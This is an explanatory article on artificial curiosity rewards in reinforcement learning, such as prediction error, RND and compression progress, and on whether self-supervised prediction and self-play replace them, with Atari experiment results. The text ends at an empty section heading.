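# Self-supervised prediction and self-play as substitutes for curiosity drives

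## What curiosity was meant to supply

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine-learning methods that reward a program for encountering things it cannot yet predict, or for getting better at predicting them. Researchers began building such programs around 1990, and for decades many of them expected that a machine with a broad range of skills would need a built-in reward of this kind. Then two other methods produced highly capable systems without one. Self-supervised prediction trains a model to predict one part of its data from another, without human labels. Large language models learn most of what they know this way, by predicting the next piece of a text. Self-play trains an agent against opponents, or on problems, supplied by copies of itself or by itself in another role. The board-game program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Whether these methods replaced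 curiosity, moved it somewhere else, or did without it depends on what curiosity was supposed to do.

### Two kinds of reward

Most of this history takes place within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The theory takes the reward as given. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that it can be any bounded function from situations to numbers. The learning algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from.

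An extrinsic reward is a training signal that comes from the task, such as a game score or a win. An intrinsic reward is one that the system computes from the learner's own state, such as its prediction errors, without reference to a task. A curiosity reward is an intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or learning.

A motive is intrinsic when someone does an activity for its own sake, not merely when the motive comes from within, though people often confuse the two. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate the difference in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* with a child doing homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it's still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who enjoys the maths problem for itself has an intrinsic motive.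 By the same reasoning, hunger is internal but not intrinsic, because it concerns food in particular, whereas a search for surprise doesn't depend on what the surprise is about.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1940s and early 1950s the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and pain, either directly or through learned association. Barto collects the findings that contradicted this account. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without a food reward. Learned association couldn't explain exploration, which appears too soon after birth and doesn't fade when no food follows.

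Daniel Berlyne, who did the most to identify what attracts animals to a situation, named novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. He also thought animals prefer a moderate amount of novelty, because too little bores them and too much repels them. In a 1957 experiment consistent with this view, Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway. The stripes on one loop looked nearly constant to a moving rat, while those on the other seemed to keep changing. Rats that at first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, but rats that began in the busier loop rarely switched.

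In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991) implemented curiosity with two learning modules. A world model predicts what the environment will do next, and a controller chooses the actions. The model learns to reduce its prediction errors, while the controller receives those errors as reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, describes this as a minimax game, since one network minimises the errors that the other maximises. As the model masters a situation, its errors and the controller's reward shrink, and the controller moves on, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

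Rewarding the controller for the model's prediction errors has a flaw. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there and the controller keeps collecting reward, even though the model can't be expected to improve. Schmidhuber (1991) identified this problem in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* and tried to fix it by rewarding improvement instead. An extra module estimates how reliable the model's predictions are, and the reward is the change in that estimate after each experience.

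He tested this in a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The gain was real, but random search was a weak baseline because it does worst in worlds like this one, where many states offer nothing to learn.

Developmental roboticists, who took infants as their model, wanted curiosity to do more than speed up learning. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) aimed to build a robot that would develop in stages, as a child rolls over before it crawls. They needed a measure of improvement that wouldn't mistake an easier situation for learning, since a robot that turns from a leaf in the wind to a white wall makes far smaller prediction errors without having learned anything. Their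 system therefore splits the robot's experience into regions of similar situations, gives each region its own predictor, and tracks how error changes within each region. The robot then picks the action that it expects to bring the steepest fall in error. On a baby's play mat, a physical robot running this program spent its time first on what was easy to learn and then on harder things, and it avoided situations in which it could learn nothing.

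### The formulas, and the noisy television

Here $o$ is the next observation, $h$ is the agent's past observations and actions, and $\theta$ is the unknown parameters of the environment, meaning the facts about how it works that the agent is trying to learn. Before $o$ occurs, the agent's model assigns it probability $p(o \mid h)$.

Prediction-error reward, also called surprisal, is high when the model gave a low probability to what then occurred:

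$$r_{\text{error}} = -\log p(o \mid h)$$

Learning progress is the gain in the log-probability of an observation once the model has learned from it:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = \log p_{\text{after}}(o \mid h) - \log p_{\text{before}}(o \mid h)$$

Schmidhuber later recast this as compression progress, which counts the bits saved in encoding everything observed so far.

Information gain is the mutual information between the observation and the unknown parameters, or how much the agent should expect $o$ to reduce its uncertainty about $\theta$:

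$$r_{\text{info}} = I(o;\theta \mid h)$$

A curious system along these lines dates from 1995. It paid the controller according to how far each experience shifted the model's estimated probabilities.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the relation that matters most here. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, one that weighs every possible environment correctly in the light of the evidence,

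$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(o \mid h)\right] = I(o;\theta \mid h) + H(o \mid h,\theta)$$

Expected prediction error equals information gain plus irreducible randomness. The left side is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation. $H(o \mid h,\theta)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew exactly how the environment works. The information gain is the mutual information, which is by definition the difference between the two.

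Suppose a switch always lights the same lamp, either red or green, and the agent has no idea which. The first press yields one bit each of prediction error, learning progress and information gain. The second press yields none of these. Next to the switch is a television that shows one of 256 patterns at random, and the agent already knows that the patterns are random. Each new pattern yields eight bits of prediction error but no learning progress or information gain, however many the agent has seen. An agent that seeks prediction error will therefore press the switch at most once and watch the television forever.

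The noisy-TV problem is the tendency of an agent rewarded for prediction error to seek out randomness it can never learn to predict. It began as a thought experiment, and experimenters later tested it by adding a noisy TV to an agent's environment.

A learner can be trapped by events that are predictable in principle as well as by truly random ones, because anything beyond its capacity to predict is like noise to it. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that keeps running into a wall at speed because it cannot predict the bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but only a learner with perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall could predict it. The equation above leaves this case out because it assumes an ideal learner.

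Researchers still use prediction error mostly because it takes little computation. Information gain requires inference over all the ways the environment might be, which is generally intractable. Learning progress, in its usual form, requires the system to retrain its model repeatedly during exploration to measure how useful each observation was. Also, in a deterministic world the randomness term is zero, so expected prediction error and information gain are the same for an ideal learner.

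Self-supervised prediction uses the quantity in the first formula, $-\log p$, as a loss that training reduces, whereas a curious controller receives it as a reward and acts to increase it. Barto warns against confusing learning from surprise, which ordinary error-correcting algorithms do, with surprise as a motive for action. A language model in training learns from surprise, but it has only a predictor and no controller, so something else has to select its next training data.

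### Three jobs

Behind the formulas lie three separate things that researchers wanted curiosity to do:

1. Find informative data.
2. Order it by difficulty.
3. Keep supplying new problems once the learner has mastered the old ones.

Finding informative data is the oldest and best understood of the jobs curiosity was meant to do. Schmidhuber (1991) identified two ways a learner can waste time, by studying parts of the world that its model already predicts well and by studying parts where the model has little prospect of improving. Statisticians had studied the same problem under the name optimal experiment design, and machine-learning researchers under the name active learning, where the aim is to choose each example so that the learner needs as few as possible. The benefit of choosing data depends on how much of it is uninformative, so a learner loses little by taking data as it comes when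 nearly all of it is worth learning from.

Researchers also disagree about what "informative" means. Schmidhuber measures it by how well the agent comes to predict the world. Barto, following the psychologist Robert White, cares more about competence, a broad set of reusable skills for controlling the environment. He holds that prediction matters only as far as those skills require it. A system could do very well by one standard and poorly by the other.

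*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot experiment that clearly shows why the order of learning matters. A robot sits in front of a joystick that steers a toy crane, and the crane can push a ball that the robot can't reach. If the robot were rewarded only when the ball moved, the algorithm would have nothing to improve on, because almost every random arm movement misses even the joystick and the reward stays at zero. Forestier and colleagues instead let the robot set its own goals for all the objects and practise whichever goal was bringing the most progress. It began with its own hand, knocked the joystick by accident, practised the joystick, discovered the crane, and was moving the ball within hours, without having been told that the ball was important.

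It's a good demonstration, but the engineers had laid out the objects so that each skill led to the next.

Curiosity was also meant to supply new problems, but the standard rewards do this less well than their reputation suggests. Once a perfect learning-progress agent in the 100-state world of 1991 has learned every deterministic reaction, its reward is zero everywhere and it has no reason to prefer any action. The reward can direct an agent toward the opportunities to learn that a world contains, but it doesn't create any. For learning to continue, either the world has to be rich enough never to run out of them, or something has to invent new problems.

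Schmidhuber tried the latter in 1997 with two adversarial policies inside one agent. They jointly designed experiments with yes-or-no outcomes and bet on the results, with the loser giving up reward to the winner. Neither gained anything from an experiment whose outcome both could predict. His *POWERPLAY* (2011) goes further by having the system repeatedly search for the simplest problem it can't yet solve and add the solution to its repertoire. Roboticists had a practical reason to want such a system. Oudeyer and colleagues observe that a robot that learns throughout its life should eventually be able to do thousands of tasks, and nobody is going to write a reward function by hand for each.

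A system can do one of these jobs without doing the others. Active learning picks good examples from a set that people have prepared, and a school syllabus puts problems in order without inventing any. We can therefore judge a supposed substitute for curiosity by which of the three jobs it does, and who or what does the others.

### Three claims

Much of the disagreement about whether machines need curiosity comes from running together three claims that call for different evidence.

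The boldest claim is that general skill requires an explicit curiosity reward, a term in the training signal that rewards novelty or learning. Researchers came close to saying this. Oudeyer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that robots "should certainly be equipped" with intrinsic motivation systems if they were to develop in an open-ended manner. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, a neurocomputational paper, called such mechanisms "likely to be key to building autonomously intelligent systems". "Likely to be key" was a reasonable forecast given what the alternatives could do at the time, but it was not a proof of necessity. A single broadly skilled system trained without such a term would be enough to refute the boldest claim.

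A more modest claim is that general skill requires something that does the same jobs as a curiosity drive, whether or not it takes the form of a reward. A system that gains general skill without a curiosity reward doesn't refute this claim, because people may have chosen its data, or an opponent may have set the difficulty. But the claim risks becoming unfalsifiable, since every successful system learned from some material, and one can always say afterward that the material must have been well chosen. To avoid this, each job has to be tested separately. If a learner does just as well when its material arrives in random order, it didn't need the ordering. If it keeps gaining broad skills on a fixed set of problems, it hasn't yet needed new ones.

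Some people consider curiosity part of general intelligence by definition. Schmidhuber's essay on 75 years of AI research, *2006* (2007), says that no theory of AI will be convincing unless it explains curiosity and creativity, "which many consider as important ingredients of intelligence". People who hold this view can say that a machine lacks something even if it passes every test. Test scores can't settle that dispute because it is about what the word "intelligence" means.

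In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue for reserving the word "curiosity" for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions as they act, choose actions for the improvement they expect, and keep what they learn beyond the current session. In open-ended settings, they also require the agent to choose for itself what to investigate. By that standard, they argue, today's language-model agents explore by sampling and not out of curiosity. They grant that several of the systems they exclude have made outstanding progress on hard problems. So even if they are right about the word, evidence that a system isn't curious is not evidence that it isn't capable.

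## Agents trained on curiosity reward alone

Most experiments with curiosity add the curiosity reward to a task reward, so it's hard to tell which of the two taught the agent. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. Many of the agents did better than chance, although none had been rewarded for scoring or winning. That's good evidence that a curiosity reward can produce skilled behaviour in a video game. It's less clear how far this extends beyond video games, because people designed the games to keep players interested.

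### Prediction error as the only reward

The design follows Schmidhuber's pairing of a world model with a controller. An embedding network turns each screen $x_t$ into a list of 512 numbers, $\phi(x_t)$. A forward model $f$ takes the current screen and the agent's action $a_t$ and predicts the embedding of the next screen. The agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

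If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, surprisal, $-\log p$, equals the squared error up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

The choice of embedding matters because raw pixels are a poor prediction target. Small irrelevant details can dominate the error, and agents that predicted pixels did poorly in every environment where Burda and colleagues compared embeddings. A good embedding would be small, keep everything important, and stay the same during training, since a changing target makes the reward unstable. None of the embeddings they compared clearly had all three properties.

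Random features come from a network whose random weights are never trained, so they are stable, but they may lose something important. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive screens. To do that, the network has to represent whatever the agent's actions affect, and it can ignore a background that changes by itself. These features shift as the network learns, and they can miss important things that the agent can't immediately influence. Deepak Pathak, who co-wrote the study, had introduced this version of curiosity with others in 2017 as the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM).

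Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells the agent a game has ended, so reward continued across deaths and a game over was just another change of screen. In ordinary training, the agent gets no reward after a game over. The curiosity reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so an agent that loses all future reward by dying has a reason to stay alive. In some games staying alive is most of the task. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of +1 for every step survived is enough for a high score. With the signal left in, a good score might have shown only that the agent had learned to survive.

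### What the agents learned

Burda and colleagues tested the agents on 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two robot simulations and two versions of a 3D maze. In the Atari games, agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a random agent in 75% of cases, and agents with random features did so in 70%. For most of training, the figures were about 71% and 67%. It's surprising that an untrained embedding did nearly as well as a trained one. They suggest that the games may be visually simpler than people had assumed.

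The Mario agent improved a great deal when more copies of the game ran in parallel. With 2,048 copies instead of 128, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The comparison is based on network updates rather than frames of play, so the larger run used sixteen times as much experience per update.

In the robot simulations, an agent controlling an ant-like body with eight joints developed something like a walk, and another controlling a paddle learned to intercept and hit two balls. The walk is hard to grade because the usual score measures progress along a track, which the curiosity reward does not encourage.

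In two-player Pong, both players were trained on curiosity reward alone, and their rallies grew longer during training. Eventually the rallies lasted so long that the emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the controls. One network with shared early layers chose the moves for both sides, so the game was closer to cooperation than competition.

Some agents did worse than random play, for instance in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In a few games the agent seemed to be minimising the score. Burda and colleagues suggest this may be because the score has little to do with novelty or because the agent explored badly.

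### Why novelty earned points

Curiosity reward alone was enough for agents to learn some skills, but not all. In ordinary one-player Pong, the episodes grew longer while the score levelled off because, according to the study, the agent was maximising bounces rather than points. It had learned to return the ball, a skill useful for winning, but nothing in its reward favoured winning. The result is respectable by Barto's standard of competence, a set of reusable skills, but only a partial success by the standard of the game.

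Burda and colleagues' explanation is that game designers are good at building curricula. A designer who wants people to keep playing puts new things behind obstacles of rising difficulty. In Super Mario Bros., moving forward reveals new scenery, and finishing a level opens the next. In Breakout, each run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so an agent that seeks unpredictable patterns also collects points. If this explanation is right, the curiosity reward served only one of the three purposes researchers had in mind for it, which was finding informative data. The designers had already taken care of the other two by putting the problems in order and supplying new ones.

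This explanation probably accounts for most of the result. Nobody had built a series of levels for the ant or the juggling paddle, so it doesn't cover them, though what they learned was fairly simple. Atlantis and Ice Hockey are also a problem for it, since those games had designers. A direct test would be to shuffle Mario's levels, or to compare games that reward novelty with games that reward repetition, but the study includes neither test.

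Curiosity reward also discourages dying. A game over returns the agent to the start, which it has already seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little reward there. Burda and colleagues observed that their agents avoided death for this reason. Removing the end-of-game signal therefore did not remove all pressure to survive, because the restart, which is also a designer's decision, brought some of it back. In a game where the score grows with time alive, this pressure could account for much of the gain over random play, and the experiment can't separate its effect from skill at anything else.

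Random play is also a low standard. Any margin over it counts as a win, so the 75% doesn't show how well the agents played. An agent whose behaviour had nothing to do with the score might still beat a random agent in roughly half the games by luck, so the baseline for the 75% is closer to 50% than to zero.

### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues didn't see their agents get stuck on randomness in the games, so they built the noisy-TV problem on purpose. They used a maze of nine rooms with a single reward of +1 in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone didn't find the goal in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. With a curiosity reward added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. This is the study's strongest case for curiosity, though the agent also had a task reward.

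They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough. An agent without the goal reward would have had even less reason to leave the television.

Because the agent held the remote control, it could trigger surprise at any time by changing the channel. Inverse-dynamics features are supposed to filter out whatever the agent can't influence, which would help against a television that flickers by itself, but the filter isn't meant to remove changes that the agent causes.

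### A prediction problem without randomness

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to keep the simplicity of prediction error while removing its attraction to noise. Their method, usually called RND, doesn't predict the future at all. A target network $g$ with fixed random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat g$ trains to reproduce those numbers. The reward is the remaining error:

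$$r(x) = \lVert \hat g(x) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

The second network copies the target well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error works as a measure of novelty.

The reasoning behind RND starts from four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too limited or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best fit. Only the shortage of examples is a good reason to explore. In RND the prediction target is never random, because the target network $g$ always gives the same output for the same screen, and the designers can choose a form for the predictor $\hat g$ that can match $g$.

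In the earlier example of a television with 256 random patterns, an agent that predicts the next pattern collects reward forever, while an RND agent collects reward only until $\hat g$ has learned 256 outputs. If the screen kept producing unfamiliar pictures, though, the RND agent would keep collecting reward until $\hat g$ generalized to pictures of that kind.

The opposite failure would be for $\hat g$ to copy $g$ so well that its error is low on every screen, even in places the agent has never been. In a test of this with images of handwritten digits, $\hat g$ was trained mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell only as the digit's share of the training data grew.

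They then ran RND without using the game score as a reward on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps, keys and locked doors in which the rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a top score of 6,700, against 4,753 for an average human player. Scores later fell from these peaks because once picking up a key had become routine, the agent had no reason to keep doing it.

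The same experiment helps show whether agents explore in order to avoid boring deaths. Some agents lost all future reward at a game over, while for others the reward carried on into the next game. If avoiding death drove exploration, the first group should have explored more, but it found fewer rooms. The paper compares the situation to a player attempting a risky jump toward a suspected secret room. The jump is worth trying because if she fails, she only has to replay the dull beginning.

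Novelty-seeking can lead agents to take risks. In runs that included the game score, agents that had collected every reward they could reliably get would start jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues think this may be because dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

The noisy-television problem also occurred inside the game. For comparison, the team trained an agent whose curiosity reward came from predicting the next screen. Everything else was unchanged, and the agent was still rewarded for the game score. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random and the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next when it was near a doorway. Its average final score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an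 agent with no curiosity reward.

RND still fails at longer plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open only one door. The last two doors block the room the agent must enter to finish the level, so it must leave two easier doors shut and save the keys. Opening an easy door earns an immediate reward, and RND gives too little reward for waiting. The agent found the solution only occasionally, by chance.

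*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) still describes RND as a prominent exploration method, chosen for its simplicity and good results. It also points out that the reward has no clear meaning. The reward is a distance between two networks' outputs rather than a count of visits, and how fast it shrinks with repeated visits depends on training details. The noisy-TV problem was also still unsettled in 2025. Most methods that reward errors in predicting the next state learn deterministic models, which limits their use in environments with randomness.

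### Better features, no game score

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) reported much stronger results in *BYOL-Explore* by changing what the agent predicts. Their world model predicts its own description of screens up to several steps ahead. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the same network, so they improve gradually as the network learns. The same prediction error trains the description and the world model and serves as the curiosity reward.

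The agent played ten Atari games, chosen as the hardest to explore, with and without the game score. The paper claims superhuman performance for the runs with the score. The table gives the highest average score the agent reached at any point in training.

| Game | Average human | Curiosity only | Curiosity plus game score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alien | 7,128 | 10,965 | 124,524 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 12.9 | 32.1 |
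| Gravitar | 3,351 | 796 | 17,015 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 22,079 | 153,124 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 5,147 | 13,518 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 1,499 | 25,176 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,496 | 33,131 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 200,081 | 358,270 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 4,298 | 11,060 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 101 | 1,980 |

The agent trained on curiosity alone beat the average human in three games, including Q*bert, where it scored nearly fifteen times as much. In Venture and Private Eye it reached less than a tenth of the human score. Comparison with humans is a much harder test than comparison with random play, and the mixed result is what one would expect if novelty and points coincide in some games but not in others. The scores slightly overstate what curiosity achieves alone, because they come from the best moment in training, which can't be picked without knowing the score.

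In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent visited more than 20 rooms on average without being rewarded for its score, compared with 17 in the best published RND result. It did so even though a game over cut off its future reward, and RND had explored less in that setting.

### When the agent has a score as well

If curiosity leads toward the same things that the score rewards, then an agent that already receives the score may not need it. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested this on 60 Atari games. They suspected that earlier gains came partly from better learning algorithms and longer training, so they gave one learner, called Rainbow, several different curiosity rewards and kept the rest of the setup fixed. The agent's total reward was

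$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the game's reward, $r_{\text{int}}$ is the curiosity reward and $\beta$ sets its weight. The candidates were RND, ICM and two rewards based on estimates of how often the agent had seen similar screens. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action it currently rates best, except for a small share of random moves.

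Curiosity helped a lot on Montezuma's Revenge. RND and the two count-based rewards averaged close to 5,000 points, while ε-greedy did poorly and ICM only just beat it. On six other games with rare rewards, curiosity made no visible difference, and on Gravitar ε-greedy scored clearly higher. Across all 60 games, the curiosity rewards raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. Tuning the settings on different games didn't change these results. Training five times as long didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

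Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that this may be because Rainbow stores past experience and replays the important moments more often, so it can learn from a rare event without revisiting it. If so, finding informative data had come to depend partly on the agent's memory and less on the reward.

In most Atari games, agents trained on the score, with a few random moves, matched agents that had a curiosity reward. These results weaken the claim that skill requires a curiosity reward, but they don't contradict the study of 54 environments, which tested what agents learn from curiosity when there is no score.

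Guo and colleagues' results suggest that curiosity helps most where random moves almost never reach a reward, provided that the features are good enough. On ten hard games, their learner beat the average human in five without any curiosity reward, six with RND, four with ICM, and eight with BYOL-Explore. BYOL-Explore made a larger difference in eight 3D tasks where the agent has to handle several objects in the right order before it gets any reward. The learner beat humans in four of these tasks with BYOL-Explore and in none without curiosity.

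### One agent, one game

The same method worked in many of the 54 environments, but each agent learned only one of them. The Breakout agent, for example, couldn't play Pong. The study therefore shows that the method applies broadly, but not whether curiosity can give one agent a broad range of skills.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested whether what agents learn on one level of Super Mario Bros. helps them on another. The agents learned level 1-1 from curiosity alone, then continued on a new level, still without a score. On level 1-2, which looks similar, they did much better than agents that started from scratch. On level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, the benefit was weaker with inverse-dynamics features and absent with random ones.

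With curiosity reward alone, BYOL-Explore did poorly on most of the eight 3D tasks and made some progress on two. BYOL-Explore also trained one agent on all eight tasks together. That agent performed strongly on five of them, but it received the task rewards as well as the curiosity reward.

Curiosity might still be useful as preparation if what an agent learns without a task speeds up its later learning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (*Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity*, 2022) trained simulated bodies for 2 million steps on curiosity alone, then for 100,000 steps on a particular task's reward. They objected that RND's fixed random target works like a memory that never stores anything new. In their version, two networks learn to imitate a third, which slowly incorporates what they learn, and the reward is the disagreement between the first two.

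On four tasks with a two-legged walker, their method averaged 780 points after the second stage, against 633 for RND and 560 for ICM. On four tasks with a four-legged body, the averages were 732, 540 and 122, so a curiosity reward like ICM's can prepare one body reasonably well and be nearly useless for another. Their table of final scores includes no agent that skipped the curiosity stage, so it can be used to rank the methods but not to measure how much that stage helped.

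## Compression progress as a reward and compression as a training loss

The video-game agents collected reward for surprise or novelty. In Schmidhuber's later theory, the reward is instead the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed. This makes curiosity similar to language modelling, because predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task. A curious agent and a language model can make the same kind of progress, but only the curious agent's progress affects what it learns from next.

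### Why a predictor is a compressor

A good code uses few bits for likely symbols and many for rare ones. The ideal code length for a symbol with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, by Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a symbol with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor that achieves almost exactly this length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models. For example, if a model always gives the letter A probability 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each, the encoder splits the interval from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so that A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75 and C gets 0.75 to 1. To encode "BA", it takes B's interval, splits it in the same proportions and keeps A's part, 0.5 to 0.625. Every binary fraction that starts with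 0.100 lies in that interval, so the three digits 100 are enough to identify it. The formula gives the same total, two bits for B and one for A. A receiver with the same model can repeat the splits to recover the letters. Rounding adds at most two bits to the whole message, however long it is.

Any compressor can also be used as a predictor, by treating a continuation as more probable the less it adds to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues generated pictures this way with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, though the results were mostly noise.

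A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its training loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is the average number of bits per token needed to send the text using the model's predictions.

But the receiver needs the model too, and the model may be far bigger than the text. Prequential coding gets round this. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a text, and both start with the same untrained network and the same training program. Alice encodes the first token with the untrained network's probabilities, which is expensive because the network knows nothing. Bob decodes it, and both of them train their copies on it in exactly the same way. Alice encodes the next token with the slightly better network, and so on. By the end Bob has the text and the trained network, although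 Alice never sent him any weights. The message has length

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $p_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ tokens. This is the sum of the losses during one pass over the data, as long as the training program records the loss on each token before it updates the model on that token. It doesn't hold for a second pass, when the model has already seen the text. Strictly, the code should also include the training program, but that is short.

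Early losses are high because the model is still learning. Let $L_{\text{final}}$ be the code length of the same text under the finished model. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, interpret the difference, $L_{\text{preq}} - L_{\text{final}}$, as how much information about the data the trained weights contain. This difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use it as a crude estimate of how much structure a model has learned.

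### Rewarding the improvement

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed an agent that stores its entire history, keeps trying to compress it, and receives reward whenever the compression improves:

$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the history up to time $t+1$, $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ are the old and new compressors, and $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs to encode history $h$. Both compressors must encode the same history so that moving to an easier scene doesn't count as learning.

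The reward is therefore a rate of change. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can encode it in few bits, and interesting while that number is still falling. An agent soon learns to predict everything in a dark room and never learns to predict white noise. Both are boring because neither offers progress. A song is boring for the same reason if you have just heard it ten times in a row, or if it is so strange that you can't find any order in it.

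A controller then learns which actions lead to further savings. Schmidhuber saw this as something missing from ordinary unsupervised learning, which "just analyzes and encodes the data but does not choose it".

A language model in training fits that description, yet it makes compression progress too, and we can work out how much. Let $C$ count only the bits needed to encode the history, leaving out the size of the predictor. Think of the encoded history as a running bill. Each new token adds its loss under the current model. Then the model trains on the token, the whole bill changes, and the reduction is Schmidhuber's reward. By the end the additions come to $L_{\text{preq}}$ and the outstanding bill is $L_{\text{final}}$, so the rewards must add up to the difference:

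$$\sum_t r_t = L_{\text{preq}} - L_{\text{final}}$$

In one pass over a corpus, a language model makes the same compression progress, measured by the same area under the loss curve, as a curious agent that observed the same tokens and learned from them in the same way. But the training program doesn't use this measure. It lowers the loss on whatever text comes next, and people have chosen that text in advance.

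### Three sources

Suppose a learner can observe three sources of symbols, and each symbol is labeled with its source. The first source is constant, so encoding it takes 0 bits per symbol. The second is a fair coin, which always takes 1 bit per symbol. The third follows a pattern that takes 1 bit per symbol at first and 0.2 bits with practice. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume this number falls linearly over 3,000 symbols and practice on one source teaches the learner nothing about the others.

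A learner that seeks prediction error has no preference at first between the coin and the pattern, because its error on each is 1 bit. After it has practised the pattern a little, its error is larger on the coin, so it goes to the coin and stays there.

A progress seeker tries all three sources and finds that only the pattern is taking fewer bits to encode over time. It practises the pattern until the number levels off at 0.2 bits. After that, no source brings any reward, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

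A passive learner trained on an equal mixture of the three sources learns the pattern as thoroughly as the progress seeker does, but it has to read 9,000 symbols to get 3,000 useful ones. Its average loss falls from $(0+1+1)/3 \approx 0.67$ bits to $(0+1+0.2)/3 = 0.4$ bits. Further training can't lower it, because the remaining loss comes from the coin's randomness and the part of the pattern that the learner can't predict.

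If a learner could choose its own data and were rewarded for low loss, it would choose constant data, predict it perfectly and learn nothing, as in Schmidhuber's dark room. Language-model training also minimises loss, but this works as an objective only because the model does not choose its data.

| Learner | What it observes | Symbols needed to learn the pattern | Final bits per symbol on the equal mixture |
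|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction-error seeker | Almost only the coin | Never learns it | About 0.67 |
| Progress seeker | The pattern, then anything | About 3,000 | 0.4 |
| Loss minimiser that picks its data | The constant | Never learns it | 0.67 |
| Passive learner | All three equally | 9,000 | 0.4 |

The passive learner and the progress seeker also make the same total progress, but the progress seeker makes it in a third of the time. Over 9,000 symbols, the passive learner uses 3,000 bits to encode the coin and 1,800 to encode the pattern. Its finished model would encode the same symbols in 3,000 and 600 bits, respectively. Its total progress is the difference, 1,200 bits, all from the pattern.

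The gap widens when learnable sources are rare. If only one source in a thousand had a learnable pattern, the passive learner would need 3 million symbols. A progress seeker would have to sample the thousand sources briefly to find the right one, and could then draw the 3,000 symbols it needs from that source.

### Language models as compressors

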